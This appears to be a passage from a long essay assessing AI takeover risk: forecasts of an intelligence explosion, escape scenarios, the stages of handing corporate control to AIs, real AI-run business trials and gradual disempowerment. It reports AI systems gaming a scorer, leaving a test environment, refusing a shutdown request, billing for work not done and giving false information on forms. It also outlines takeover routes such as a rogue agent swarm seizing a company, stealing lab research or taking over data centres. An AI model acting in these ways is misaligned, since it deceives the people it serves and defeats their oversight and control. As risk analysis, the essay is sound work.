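Several forecasters nevertheless expect the general version within a year or so. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario "AI 2027", changed its mind most abruptly. In August, its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported that its forecasts had moved only slightly earlier. In November, five days after METR's assessment, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. The term means AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers, even if they were the best in the world, than lose its AIs. The forecasters also gave a 35–65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

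They calculated that METR's figures imply a 1.7-fold speed-up from AI alone. Even the most aggressive version of their August forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. They then estimated the date of the superhuman researcher in several ways:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent rate of progress in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend self-reports of how much AI speeds up staff | Mid-2028 |
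| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing effect that each gain in capability has on software work | July or December 2027 |
| Use a toy model of an explosion driven by software alone | Some time in 2027 |
| Keep only the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

The close agreement between the dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because much of the input comes from one company, Anthropic. If its recent pace proves temporary, several of the dates will shift together. Lifland and colleagues published in a hurry and warn that their modelling may contain errors, though they think errors are very unlikely to undermine the main conclusions.

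Patel's forecast changed almost as much. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By mid-November, Patel expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Besides METR's finding, the evidence included Anthropic's report that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February.

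Patel argues mainly by analogy with mathematics. AI is best at well-defined problems whose answers it can check. The philosopher Toby Ord has objected that there is little sign of AI asking powerful new questions, which matter a great deal in mathematics, where the aim is understanding. Patel replies that such questions matter much less in AI research, where a company mainly wants to know whether a method works. An AI that tries thousands of combinations of known ideas could therefore make a lot of progress.

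A critic, Cindy Wu, answered that the hard part is defining a measure of progress that an AI can't game, and producing the data to improve on it. Patel (2026) replies in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* that good measures exist, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. On data, Patel cites a study commissioned by the podcast, which found that better data explained more of the progress in early-stage training since 2019 than better model designs did, and that the data improved mainly through filtering and machine-written text. AI researchers do that work without expert knowledge of other fields, so an AI could plausibly take it over. Wu's worry about gaming is harder to dismiss, because OpenAI's agents put so much effort into fooling a scorer over the summer.

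Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is skeptical that an intelligence explosion will happen soon. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation with Kokotajlo published by Patel (2026), he gave about a 20% chance of one producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

Erdil and Kokotajlo disagree about how long *q* in the growth condition stays below 1 when computing is fixed. Erdil grants that better AIs would use a fixed stock of chips more efficiently, but doubts that this would continue through the many tenfold improvements needed to fit something like ten years of progress into six months. METR's evidence can't settle this, since it covers one doubling of the pace in a company whose computing was growing. Erdil's 20% therefore deserves to be taken as seriously as Kokotajlo's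 figure, and even 20% within about two years is high for a step that critics used to dismiss.

### Escape first or explosion first?

All these forecasts concern AIs in the data centres of rich companies. An escaped AI would lose much of what makes the fast forecasts plausible.

An escaped AI's worst loss would be computing. *Dylan Patel* (Patel, 2026), an August 2026 conversation with Patel, covered how Anthropic and OpenAI were on track to control most of the world's usable computing within a few years. If they are, the hardware overhang is inside the laboratories, and an escaped AI would have only the computing that remains outside them.

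Suppose an escaped AI obtains 1% of the computing it had before. It can run only a hundredth as many copies and experiments, so in the simple model its research slows down a hundredfold. A doubling that took a month would now take more than eight years. The true slowdown is probably smaller, because a hundred copies do less than a hundred times the work of one. But even a thirtyfold slowdown turns one month into two and a half years. Stolen machines scattered across the internet would also work together more slowly than chips in one data centre.

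Losing the data may matter less. If most improvements come from filtering and machine-written text, a capable AI could do much of this work outside the company. How much losing the staff would matter depends on when the AI leaves. Before AIs become superhuman researchers, human judgement still adds something, but afterwards, by definition, the company would rather lose its staff than its AIs.

The laboratory would also keep improving its AIs after the escape. If it keeps doubling their capability every month, they will be 64 times as capable after six months, while the escaped AI will have hardly changed. The laboratory could use the new AIs to track it down. If the new AIs are misaligned too, they will be more dangerous than the escaped AI.

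An AI that improves itself before escaping avoids these losses. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, describes such a sequence. In Häggström's summary (*Timelines are getting crazy short*, 2026), AI improves itself inside a company until a rogue swarm of internal agents effectively controls the company. The swarm then copies itself out, and billions of superhuman copies take over the internet's infrastructure before overthrowing the US government. Speaking as a private citizen, Christiano told Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026) there was a one-in-three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year if nobody slowed down. The chance that such an AI would attack is lower, since his estimate covers only whether it exists.

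Break-outs are likely to come before any intelligence explosion. The July agents left their test environment although they were far from superintelligent, and in Palisade's experiment, ordinary models copied other models between servers. But nothing in either case suggests that an AI improved faster once it was outside, and the July agents still had their developer's computing power.

An AI that escapes before it is superintelligent could still become so quickly in a few ways. It might discover an algorithm so efficient that it needs only a small number of chips. It might break into a large data centre and use it unnoticed. Or it might remain outside the laboratories and steal their improvements as they make them. Christiano thinks the leading companies protect their models and research secrets poorly enough for a foreign state to steal them, and an AI highly skilled at hacking might use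 the same weaknesses.

The invented example should therefore have two versions of the escape scenario. The figures below are also invented, and they assume that the AI has misaligned goals and that the earlier steps have happened.

| Order | Steps | Product |
|---|---|---|
| Escape first | Gets out and stays free: 0.38; quickly becomes superintelligent outside: 0.05; takes control and causes a catastrophe: 0.5 | 0.0095 |
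| Explosion first | Quickly becomes superintelligent in the laboratory: 0.3; gets out: 0.9; takes control and causes a catastrophe: 0.5 | 0.135 |

If the two orders are independent given misaligned goals, the chance of at least one occurring is about 0.143. Multiplying this by the 0.3 probability of misaligned goals gives about 4.3%, compared with 1.5% in the original example. Nearly all of the 4.3% comes from cases where the intelligence explosion happens before the escape. Someone who thinks the probability of an explosion in the laboratory is too high can use 0.1 instead, which lowers the total to about 1.6%. With either figure, the laboratory's guards would probably be trying to contain an AI that was already superintelligent.

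### From superintelligence to catastrophe

Even a superintelligence has to do something before it has power, and doing things takes time. In 2008 Yudkowsky had suggested that self-improvement, once past a critical point, would reach superintelligence within weeks. Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, a paper from November 2026, examines what would have to follow for the catastrophe to be fast as well. Luuk breaks this down into six conditions:

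| Condition | Content |
|---|---|
| T1 | A superintelligent agent exists |
| T2 | It already has the knowledge it needs (T2a) or lacks some of it (T2b) |
| T3 | If it lacks knowledge, it acquires it quickly (T3a) or slowly (T3b) |
| T4 | It turns knowledge into control over something catastrophic quickly (T4a) or slowly (T4b) |
| T5 | Enough knowledge and enough control make it able to cause a catastrophe |
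| T6 | It misuses that ability quickly (T6a), eventually or never |

A fast catastrophe follows if

T1 and (T2a or (T2b and T3a)) and T4a and T5 and T6a

Luuk uses "fast" to mean minutes to a couple of weeks and "slow" to mean months to years. A catastrophe that took three months would therefore count as slow, though the escape scenario allows that much time. T6 restates the value claim, which Luuk assumes in order to study the rest of the chain. T1 also assumes what Erdil doubts, so the chain mainly tests what happens after a takeoff.

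Luuk describes three routes through the chain:

- **Disaster waiting to happen.** A system that could cause a catastrophe already exists, and only a narrow authorisation step protects it. The AI needs no new knowledge, just the authorisation.
- **Digital-first escalation.** Everything decisive happens on computers, such as moving money or reconfiguring cloud services. The AI can learn by trial and error at machine speed.
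- **Physical-domain innovation.** The AI needs a new technology, such as advanced nanotechnology or a novel biological agent. It has to run experiments, and these take as long as they take.

Luuk's main claim, about the physical route, is that intelligence helps in choosing which idea to test but doesn't make cells grow faster. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it only in 2012. Archimedes may have been as clever as Einstein but could not have found relativity, because the observations and mathematics it depended on did not exist yet. Luuk concludes that T3a fails for many physical technologies.

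A simulation puts numbers on this. An agent searches for useful discoveries by testing one hypothesis at a time. With probability β it picks the best one available, and otherwise it picks at random. If a share *f* of the hypotheses is useful, the chance that a test succeeds is

β + (1 − β) × *f*

Luuk sets β at 0.9 for a superintelligence and 0.1 for an ordinary agent. If a tenth of the hypotheses are useful, their chances of choosing a useful one are 0.91 and 0.19, so the superintelligence is 4.8 times as fast. If half are useful, it is only 1.7 times as fast. However rare useful hypotheses become, it can't be more than 9 times as fast (0.9 / 0.1). Even an agent that always chose perfectly needed 902 units of time in the physical version of the simulation, compared with 9.4 in the digital version.

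These results follow largely from the assumptions. The ceiling of nine comes from choosing 0.9 and 0.1, and the hundredfold gap comes mostly from making a physical test take 100 times as long as a digital one. The simulated superintelligence can't run many experiments at once, invent a quicker test or replace an experiment with a calculation, all of which a clever experimenter would try first. Luuk presents the simulation as an illustration and acknowledges that it leaves out knowledge gained by reasoning alone.

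The argument about physical experiments is still sound, but it applies to only one of the three routes. Luuk accepts that digital escalation could be fast where no independent check blocks it. The escape scenario relies mainly on this kind of escalation, since the AI gathers money, computing power and influence before it acts openly. Luuk's objection does apply if the AI invents nanotechnology within two weeks, but an author can avoid it by removing the nanotechnology.

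### Takeoff measured by physical technology

Experiments matter more once the question is how long a lead lasts. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) finds the usual definition of takeoff too vague, because people disagree about what counts as human-level AI or superintelligence. Cotra proposes measuring how many years of progress, at the old human pace, fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft would make in each calendar year if AI took over all their intellectual work.

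In the fast view, AI automates AI research and produces an immensely superhuman AI within months. That AI then needs only days to months to create technologies that would have taken people centuries. In the slow view, this feedback loop starts only once AI and robots also run the chip factories and the rest of the supply chain. The world still becomes unrecognisable, but over several years. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the risk expect no takeoff, and think AI will speed up research modestly or just keep it from slowing down.

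The measure connects takeoff speed to a decisive strategic advantage. Suppose one AI is six months ahead of its rivals. If physical technology advances ten years per calendar year, that lead amounts to five years of technology, roughly the gap between two generations of equipment. At 400 years per calendar year, it amounts to two centuries, and the rivals' weapons would be about as outdated as muskets are today. If Luuk is right about experiments, rates near 400 are implausible for most technologies, and a short lead gives much less of an advantage.

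The measure works as an early warning only if takeoff is slow. In the slow view, robots and automated factories spread before the most powerful AI arrives. In the fast view, physical technology hardly changes during the software explosion, so the absence of a boom in robotics or materials is little evidence that no such explosion is under way.

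## Would people give an AI control of a corporation?

The handover scenario doesn't require a sudden rise in intelligence, but it does require people to give an AI real power over a company. In the invented example, the probability of that was 40%. Several groups let AIs run small businesses in 2025 and 2026, which provides some evidence. Most of these businesses lost money, but the experiments also show how readily people give AIs control.

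### The stages of delegation

Authority over a company usually passes in stages. An assessor can tell which stage a company has reached by following an ordinary decision, such as a purchase, from start to finish.

| Stage | What the AI does | Observable sign |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Recommends; people decide and act | The AI has no password or account with which it could act |
| Approval | Prepares an action that a person must release | Every order carries the name of someone who signed it off |
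| Veto | Acts unless someone stops it | Orders go out that nobody has read |
| Command | Sets goals for employees or other AIs | Staff get their targets and shifts from the AI |
| Lock-in | Makes decisions that nobody can in practice overrule | The company can't get through a day with the AI switched off |

One company can be at different stages for different tasks. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a shop in the company's offices run by an AI called Claudius. Claudius set prices itself, which is the veto stage, but it could not pay suppliers and had to ask a person before each purchase. A later version in the Wall Street Journal's newsroom could place orders of up to $80 each, according to PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI*. An assessor can track how a spending cap like this rises from year to year.

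Andon Labs, the startup that helped Anthropic set up the shop, also opened a store in San Francisco under an AI manager called Luna. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in the AI's voice, describes dozens of decisions a day on orders, prices and staff schedules, most of them made without human input. That puts much of the store at the veto stage and its scheduling at the command stage. But dismissals were still at the approval stage in August 2026. Despite headlines that Luna had fired an employee, Pandey (2026) reports in *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* that the AI only recommended the dismissal, and that humans reviewed it and carried it out.

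When little is at stake, people may let AI agents act without their approval. In Anthropic's *Project Deal*, agents bought and sold employees' real belongings without asking the employees to confirm any of the deals.

A signature is little evidence of human control if the person signing never refuses. An assessor should therefore ask how often people refuse, and could add a deliberately bad order to the queue to see whether anyone catches it. The veto stage has a similar weakness, because people can see a warning and still let the AI continue, as OpenAI's staff did in June.

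None of these businesses came near lock-in. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a demonstration in which a journalist asked one of Andon's AIs to shut itself down and return control to a person, and it refused. The refusal is uncomfortable, but Andon could still have switched the AI off without losing much, and lock-in depends on how much a company would lose by doing so.

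### Why people would release an AI

Sotala gives several reasons why people might voluntarily release an AI, the most obvious being profit. An AI manager could think faster than a human one, take in more information at once and waste no effort on office politics. The profit motive applies even to narrow AIs and gets stronger as AIs improve.

Armed forces face the same pressure. The US military has sought to move the operators of robotic weapons from "in the loop", where they must order each attack, to "on the loop", where they supervise and can intervene. Sotala cites three motives from the philosopher Robert Sparrow: remote control needs communication links that an enemy can jam, air combat is becoming too fast for human reactions, and human operators are expensive and make mistakes when bored. Speed and cost matter to companies too. In high-frequency trading, profits already depend on beating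 other traders by fractions of a second.

Criminals have a different reason to give an AI control, which is to reduce their own risk. The law professor Lynn LoPucki argued in 2017 that if someone gives an AI a general goal, such as making money, and the AI decides by itself to commit a crime, prosecutors may be able to charge its creator with recklessness at most. A terrorist group could let an AI plan and pay for an attack without putting its own members at risk.

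Other people might release an AI because they believe it is right. A few philosophers have asked whether machines could have moral rights, and a designer might come to see an AI as a child who deserves its freedom.

Developers may be confident in an AI because they think it is too weak to be dangerous, and so see no reason to confine it, or because they believe, rightly or wrongly, that it shares human values. In a company, a few years of good results could lead to either belief.

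The last reason is desperation. Someone who is dying or losing a war may rationally release a dangerous AI for a small chance of rescue. The shareholders of a company close to bankruptcy are in a similar but milder position, because they will lose their money if nothing changes.

The experiments suggest that people also hand over control out of curiosity, a reason missing from Sotala's list. Andon signed a three-year lease for the San Francisco store and gave Luna a budget of up to $100,000, although its founders told reporters they didn't expect the store to make much money, according to SFist (2026). These early handovers show that people are willing to try giving an AI control, but they are poor evidence that competition is already forcing anyone to do so.

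### How competition forces the second company

In an invented example, two shipping companies each make $10 million a year under human managers. A company that puts an AI in charge saves $4 million a year. If only one company does this, it also takes customers worth $3 million in profit from the other. If both do, neither gains customers, and competition makes them pass the whole saving on to customers through lower prices. Each AI has a 5% chance each year of making a mistake that costs its company $40 million, so mistakes cost each company using an AI an average of $2 million a year.

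| | B keeps human managers | B puts an AI in charge |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps human managers** | A: $10m, B: $10m | A: $7m, B: $15m |
| **A puts an AI in charge** | A: $15m, B: $7m | A: $8m, B: $8m |

Whatever B does, A earns more by delegating, and the same is true of B. Both companies therefore delegate, and each ends up with $8 million, less than it had at the start. If either stopped delegating on its own, its profit would fall to $7 million. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

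The result depends on how reliable the AI is. If its mistakes cost $5 million a year on average, the first company to delegate still makes $12 million instead of $10 million. But its rival would make only $5 million by following, compared with $7 million by holding out. With these figures, the first company gains by delegating if mistakes cost less than $7 million a year, but delegation spreads to its rival only if they cost less than $3 million. So one company's decision to put an AI in charge is weak evidence that its competitors will do the same.

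New companies can take more risk because they have less to lose. An established company bears the whole $40 million loss, but a startup with $1 million in assets goes bankrupt after losing the first million, and its customers and creditors bear the rest. The startup's own expected loss is therefore only $50,000 a year. Sotala expects startups to try AI control first and then put pressure on established companies. Lukas Petersson, who co-founded Andon Labs, also told Fortune's conference that the danger to existing companies would come from new ones with no humans in them.

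### Advice that nobody dares reject

A company can lose control to an AI without delegating anything to it. In Sotala's example, an AI is confined but effectively in control because its advice has never been wrong and nobody wants to risk their job by going against it.

Fear of blame can lead managers to defer to an AI. Suppose a manager thinks there is a 70% chance that the AI's latest recommendation is wrong. If the manager follows it and it fails, everyone who trusted the system shares the blame, but if the manager rejects it and it was right, the manager is blamed alone. Following the advice is therefore safer for the manager's career, even though the manager expects it to hurt the company. People may also lack the time or knowledge to check the advice, especially once acting on it has become routine.

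None of this requires a very capable AI. Sotala cites cases that the mathematician Cathy O'Neil collected in 2016, in which schools dismissed teachers whom a statistical model had rated ineffective, and courts gave harsher sentences to people whom a model had classed as likely to reoffend. Some of the people involved doubted the results and could give plausible reasons for their doubts, but they still deferred to the model unless they could prove an error.

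Such a company would appear to be at the advice stage, because its AI has no passwords and doesn't sign anything. The assessor therefore has to look at how people respond to the advice. If they accepted every recommendation last year, either the advice was excellent or nobody was checking it, and planting an error in the recommendations would help the assessor tell which. It would also help to find out what happened to the last person who overruled the AI and turned out to be wrong.

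### Companies with no human members

Could an AI hold a company in its own right? In 2015 the law professor Shawn Bayern described a way to do this under American law, which Sotala summarises:

1. A person registers a limited liability company (LLC), whose owners are called members.
2. The person adopts an operating agreement under which an AI manages the company.
3. The person leaves, so that the company has no human member.

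This leaves a legal entity that software controls, which LoPucki calls an "algorithmic entity". It could lease property, sign contracts, open bank accounts and go to court, and its creators could remain anonymous. Where the law requires a company to have owners, LoPucki suggests a network of companies that own one another. Sotala adds that someone could give each of many AIs a company and a little money, risking only that money for the chance of a large profit.

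The obvious objection to step 3 is that, under the uniform act on which many American states base their LLC laws, a company that has no members for 90 days in a row generally has to dissolve. LoPucki's network is meant to avoid this by giving every company another company as a member, but a court might reject the arrangement. Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, also requires every director of an ordinary corporation to be a natural person.

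Since 2021 Wyoming has let software on a blockchain manage certain LLCs, but Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from recognising an AI as a legal person. The Utah law may not rule out Bayern's approach, in which the company is the legal person and the AI only manages it.

The handover scenario doesn't depend on any of this. In San Francisco, Andon Labs signed the store's lease and formally employs the two workers Luna selected, so the store legally belongs to an ordinary company with human owners. The shipping company's board could delegate in the same way and stay in office as a formality. Bayern's route matters more for criminals, and for an AI with no human owner willing to sign on its behalf.

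### What happened when AIs ran businesses

In the first phase of Project Vend, in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran Anthropic's office shop for about a month and lost money. Employees talked it into selling them tungsten cubes well below cost, and at one point it claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) stated that none of the startup's agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly stepped in.

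The second phase went better. It used newer models with better tools and required them to research prices and delivery times before making a customer an offer. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and Anthropic gives the required procedures much of the credit.

Anthropic gives little credit to Seymour Cash, the AI chief executive it placed above Claudius. Discounts fell by about 80%, but Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them, and it tripled the number of refunds. Cash and Claudius ran on the same underlying model and had many of the same blind spots. When an employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a fixed price, both were ready to agree until someone pointed out that a 1958 law bans such contracts. Shared blind spots are a problem for any company that hopes to replace its human approvers with another AI.

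Larger businesses proved harder. Andon opened a café in Stockholm in April 2026 under Mona, an AI based on Google's Gemini. Mona arranged the electricity, advertised for staff and obtained a permit for outdoor seating. But within about a month, Mona had spent over $16,000 of its $21,000 budget and sold only $5,700 worth of goods, according to Landymore (2026) in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Its orders included 3,000 rubber gloves and some canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. An Andon employee suggested that Mona forgot old orders once they no longer fitted into its context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

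High start-up costs could explain those early losses but not the later ones. According to *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026), the café usually had fewer than ten purchases a day in November, and on many days the cost of running the AI matched or exceeded the café's revenue.

Luna also forgot to schedule any staff for the store's opening day. Stan (2026) reports in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that Luna forgot the policy it had written, then recommended dismissing the employee, who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. By September the store had no customers and was losing money fast, according to the headline of Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

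Some agents behaved worse. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes giving each of seven models $300, a computer and the instruction to make as much money as possible. After 72 hours they had earned nothing. One had billed strangers more than $12,000 for work it hadn't done, and another had collected about 780 job seekers' email addresses and sent them spam. Starting with an established business didn't help much either. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, the model took over a working phone app with 61 users. A day later the app had 66 users, no new revenue and a loss of $447.

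The newest test used some of the strongest public models. For Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three models each started five real businesses with $1,000 apiece and ran them for 77 hours from 30 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*, gives the results:

| Model | Sales | Average loss per business | How it behaved |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $89 | Advertised little and turned away willing customers |
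| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $203 | Sold steadily but spent heavily on advertising |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $256 | Promised goods it didn't have and gave false birth dates on forms |

All 15 businesses lost money, even before counting the cost of computing. Astra ranked well because it did almost nothing. Fable came closer to running a business, but only 1.7% of people who clicked its ads bought something, compared with about 4% for a typical human-run business.

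AI models have done better at running simulated businesses than real ones. In Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. GPT-6 Astra finished with about $15,500 on average, and the best score has been rising by about $800 a month. The suppliers cheat and the customers demand refunds, but a well-stocked machine with sensible prices is sure to find buyers, which the real businesses mostly failed to do.

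The real tests are probably too harsh in one way for judging the handover scenario. Most human founders would also struggle to make a profit from a new business in 77 hours, whereas an AI that takes over a shipping company inherits its customers, ships and staff. The forgetfulness and the false invoices are harder to excuse, because they would do far more damage in a large company.

### The case for slow delegation

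Anthropic concluded from Project Vend that the gap between "capable" and "completely robust" remains wide. This gap is the main reason to expect a slow handover. An AI that makes 30 decisions a day and gets one in a thousand wrong makes about 11 mistakes a year. In a café, a mistake means ordering too many gloves, but in a shipping company it could mean losing a cargo and having to pay for it.

Even Petersson, whose business is AI-run companies, expects large firms to take longer. In June 2026 he estimated that full replacement was zero years away for a vending machine business, perhaps two for a company like Walmart and perhaps five for health care. The losses in Stockholm and in the December test make two years for Walmart look optimistic.

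But an AI doesn't have to be flawless before a company stops checking its work. The shipping company's AI makes mistakes that cost an average of $2 million a year. Suppose a team of human approvers costs $1 million a year and prevents three quarters of the damage. The team saves $1.5 million, so the company keeps it. If the AI improves until its mistakes cost only $1 million a year, the same team saves $750,000, which is less than it costs, so the company lets the team go and moves from approval to veto.

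The company's calculation also leaves out harm to anyone else, and a large possible loss doesn't always deter firms. A software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 2012, and financial firms still let algorithms trade with enormous sums. When an AI's work is easy to check, companies can delegate it very quickly, as Anthropic did in its own AI research during 2026.

A record of few mistakes is also poor evidence about an AI's goals. The dangerous AI in the handover scenario does excellent work until late in the story. Its company would see its error rate fall and remove the human checks at the usual point. A company concerned about reliability would reject a clumsy AI, or one that sends false invoices in its first week, but it would accept a competent AI with a hidden goal.

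The failures of 2026 are therefore better evidence about when companies will put AIs in charge than about whether they will. The invented example runs to 2070, and AIs would still forget their orders by then only if progress had almost completely stopped. Raising the figure for the first step from 40% to 60% seems reasonable, given competitive pressure and how readily people already delegate. This raises the probability of a handover catastrophe, given misaligned goals, from 0.10 to 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15. The same evidence supports a much lower figure for a 2030 deadline, because a large company would have to trust an AI with its survival within about four years.

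## Could control of corporations become control of the planet?

An AI that runs a shipping company controls ships, contracts and bank accounts. But it doesn't write laws or command soldiers, and its customers can leave. The handover scenario needs several more steps before AIs control most of the world.

| Link | What would have to be true | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Market share | The company keeps growing after it has won its own industry, or it sells something every industry needs | Competition law, or a rival that is just as good |
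| Imitation by rivals | Companies with human managers lose too much business to survive | Costly AI mistakes, or a rule that binds the whole industry |
| Dependence of suppliers and governments | Replacing the AIs would take longer than people could do without their work | Trained staff, stocks, and systems that people can run by hand |
| Political influence | Money and useful advice turn into favourable laws, and voters accept it | Limits on lobbying, hostile voters, or officials with other sources of advice |
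| Control of force | Soldiers and police can't or won't act against the AIs | Weapons that need people to operate them |
| Loss of the means to reverse | No country can manage without AI, or those that can are too weak to matter | A large economy that keeps people in charge |

A scenario may not need every step between AI control of corporations and AI control of the planet. For example, a government that can't collect taxes without AI has little ability to resist AI control, even if no AI has ever lobbied it.

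### From one company to the whole economy

Dominating a single industry gives a company only limited power over the world economy, because single industries are small. Suppose the shipping company accounts for 0.01% of world output and all shipping for 1%. If it took over the entire industry, other companies would still produce 99% of world output. To reach 10%, the company's share would have to grow a thousandfold. That takes about 30 years if the company grows by 30% a year and the world economy by 3%. Hardly any large company has grown that fast for that long, and competition authorities would have decades to react.

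A company that sells AI has a shorter path to global control, because its customers are in every industry. If fifty shipping companies rent their AI managers from the same supplier, the market looks competitive. But if those AIs have the same goals, a single misaligned AI could in effect be running all fifty companies. An assessor should therefore find out who supplies the models as well as who owns the companies.

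As the two-company example showed, when a company delegates work to an AI, its rivals do the same only if the AI is reliable enough. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes other pressures to delegate. A human expert takes years to train, while a company can copy an AI for the price of the computing. Employers must also deal with minimum wages, safety rules and payroll taxes, few of which apply to AIs.

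Expectations about AI can also make it more necessary. If students think AI will soon do the work of port schedulers, they won't train as schedulers, and companies won't pay to train them. The supply of human schedulers then shrinks before the AI is good enough to replace them.

Dependence can be put as a comparison between two lengths of time. If *R* is the time it would take to restore a service under human management and *S* is the time people could survive without it, removing the AIs becomes disastrous when

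*R* > *S*

A region that has six weeks of food but needs six months to train new port staff has passed this point. *R* rises each time a worker retires, and *S* falls each time a warehouse closes because deliveries have become reliable. A government could measure both, for instance by switching off the AIs in one port for a weekend.

### One dominant AI or many

The scenario can end with one AI whose company dominates or with many AIs that together leave people without influence.

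For the first version, an AI company is a better candidate than a shipping company. *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (Steckler, 2026) quotes a version from Cotra's essay on the Hugging Face incident. As staff hand over more work, a rogue swarm of agents gains control of an AI company and the development of its future models. By then, governments and armed forces may depend fully on those models, which would let the swarm seize power by force. This version relies heavily on the last three links in the table. The authorities would also have a single company to inspect, break up or nationalise, provided they acted while they still could.

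In the version with many AIs, no single system has to hold much power. Control shifts mainly through imitation and dependence, so authorities have no central organization to shut down. Competition law may make matters worse. Splitting a dominant company into five would stop a single company from taking over, but the five would compete harder, and each would have more reason to drop its human managers.

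### Getting what can be measured

Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) is the best-known account of the version with many AIs. It assumes people fail to solve intent alignment, meaning they can't build AIs that reliably try to do what their operators want.

In the first part of the story, AIs get very good at goals that people can measure over short periods. An AI can learn by trial and error to persuade someone to vote for a candidate, but not to help that person judge whether the candidate would make society better, because no quick measurement shows whether the help worked. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime by discouraging reports as well as by preventing crimes.

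Companies whose AIs maximise measured profit end up manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors in these companies try to use their returns to change the world, but their advisers manipulate them into believing they have succeeded. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system becomes too complicated for them to repair, so they give that job to AIs too, and those AIs again pursue something measurable.

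The second part concerns AIs that seek influence for its own sake. Such an AI would perform well in training because that is a way to gain influence, so developers could easily select it by accident. It would then make itself useful and look harmless. It would have less reason to behave once society could no longer recover from many automated systems failing together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a chain of failures, which would leave the influence-seeking AIs in place. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order and find that it is ignored.

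One objection to the second part is that the most influential AIs have the most to lose from a collapse, so they might police the others. By Shulman's inequality, this would stop working if they expected people to take their influence back. A half-hearted attempt to reverse the handover could be more dangerous than leaving it alone or reversing it quickly.

The first part has more evidence behind it, including the attempts by OpenAI's agents to fool their scorer in July 2026. But OpenAI could tell afterwards that the agents had cheated. Christiano's story requires that people eventually can't tell when AIs cheat, and the incident doesn't show how close we are to that point.

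### When institutions stop needing people

Kulveit and colleagues reach a similar ending without assuming that intent alignment fails. They argue that AI would weaken the two things that keep economies, cultures and states serving people reasonably well. The first is that people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The second is that these institutions need human work and thought to function, so they have to keep people alive, fairly healthy and willing to cooperate.

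People supply most of the economy's work and demand. Workers receive about 60% of US output, a share that has stayed stable for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of output. If AIs replace workers, wages fall as a share of income, and companies have less reason to make what people want.

In culture, AIs compete with human artists, commentators and companions. People then form their opinions partly from material that no human wrote, which makes it harder for them to agree on what is wrong and organise against it.

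Government officials who rely on AI need fewer human employees, and a state funded mainly by taxes on AI companies' profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

These changes reinforce one another. Voters might use the state to protect jobs, but companies that profit from replacing workers can spend some of the profit on lobbying and persuasion. The resulting laws let them replace more workers.

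People might not object at first, because their incomes could rise even as their share of the economy shrinks. Suppose an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the workers' share falls from 60% to 10%. Their income rises from 60 units to 100. But if the state taxes all income at one rate, the share of its revenue that comes from workers also falls from 60% to 10%. Kulveit and colleagues call it relative disempowerment when people live well but have little say.

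Disempowerment becomes absolute when people can't meet their basic needs. AI companies compete with households for land, energy and raw materials, and can outbid them. If the price of everything workers buy triples, their 100 units buy only what 33 used to buy, which is little more than half of what they had at the start.

Chin describes a similar pathway, in which AI displaces workers and people end up unable to afford to survive. Chin concludes that much of the risk management would have to happen after AIs are in use, by controlling how society adopts them and making sure people's needs are met.

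### Does this need misaligned AI?

Absolute disempowerment could cause ten million deaths even if every AI obeys. In one scenario, every AI manager is perfectly aligned with its shareholders and does exactly what they ask, within the law. One buys farmland for data centres, another buys the electricity that used to pump water, and a third lobbies successfully against a tax that would have paid for food aid.

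The owners could tell their obedient AIs to stop, but an owner who gives up profitable land loses business to those who don't, so each may prefer to continue even if all would like everyone to stop. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI work may become too fast, large and complex for owners to oversee, and that some AIs may effectively own themselves.

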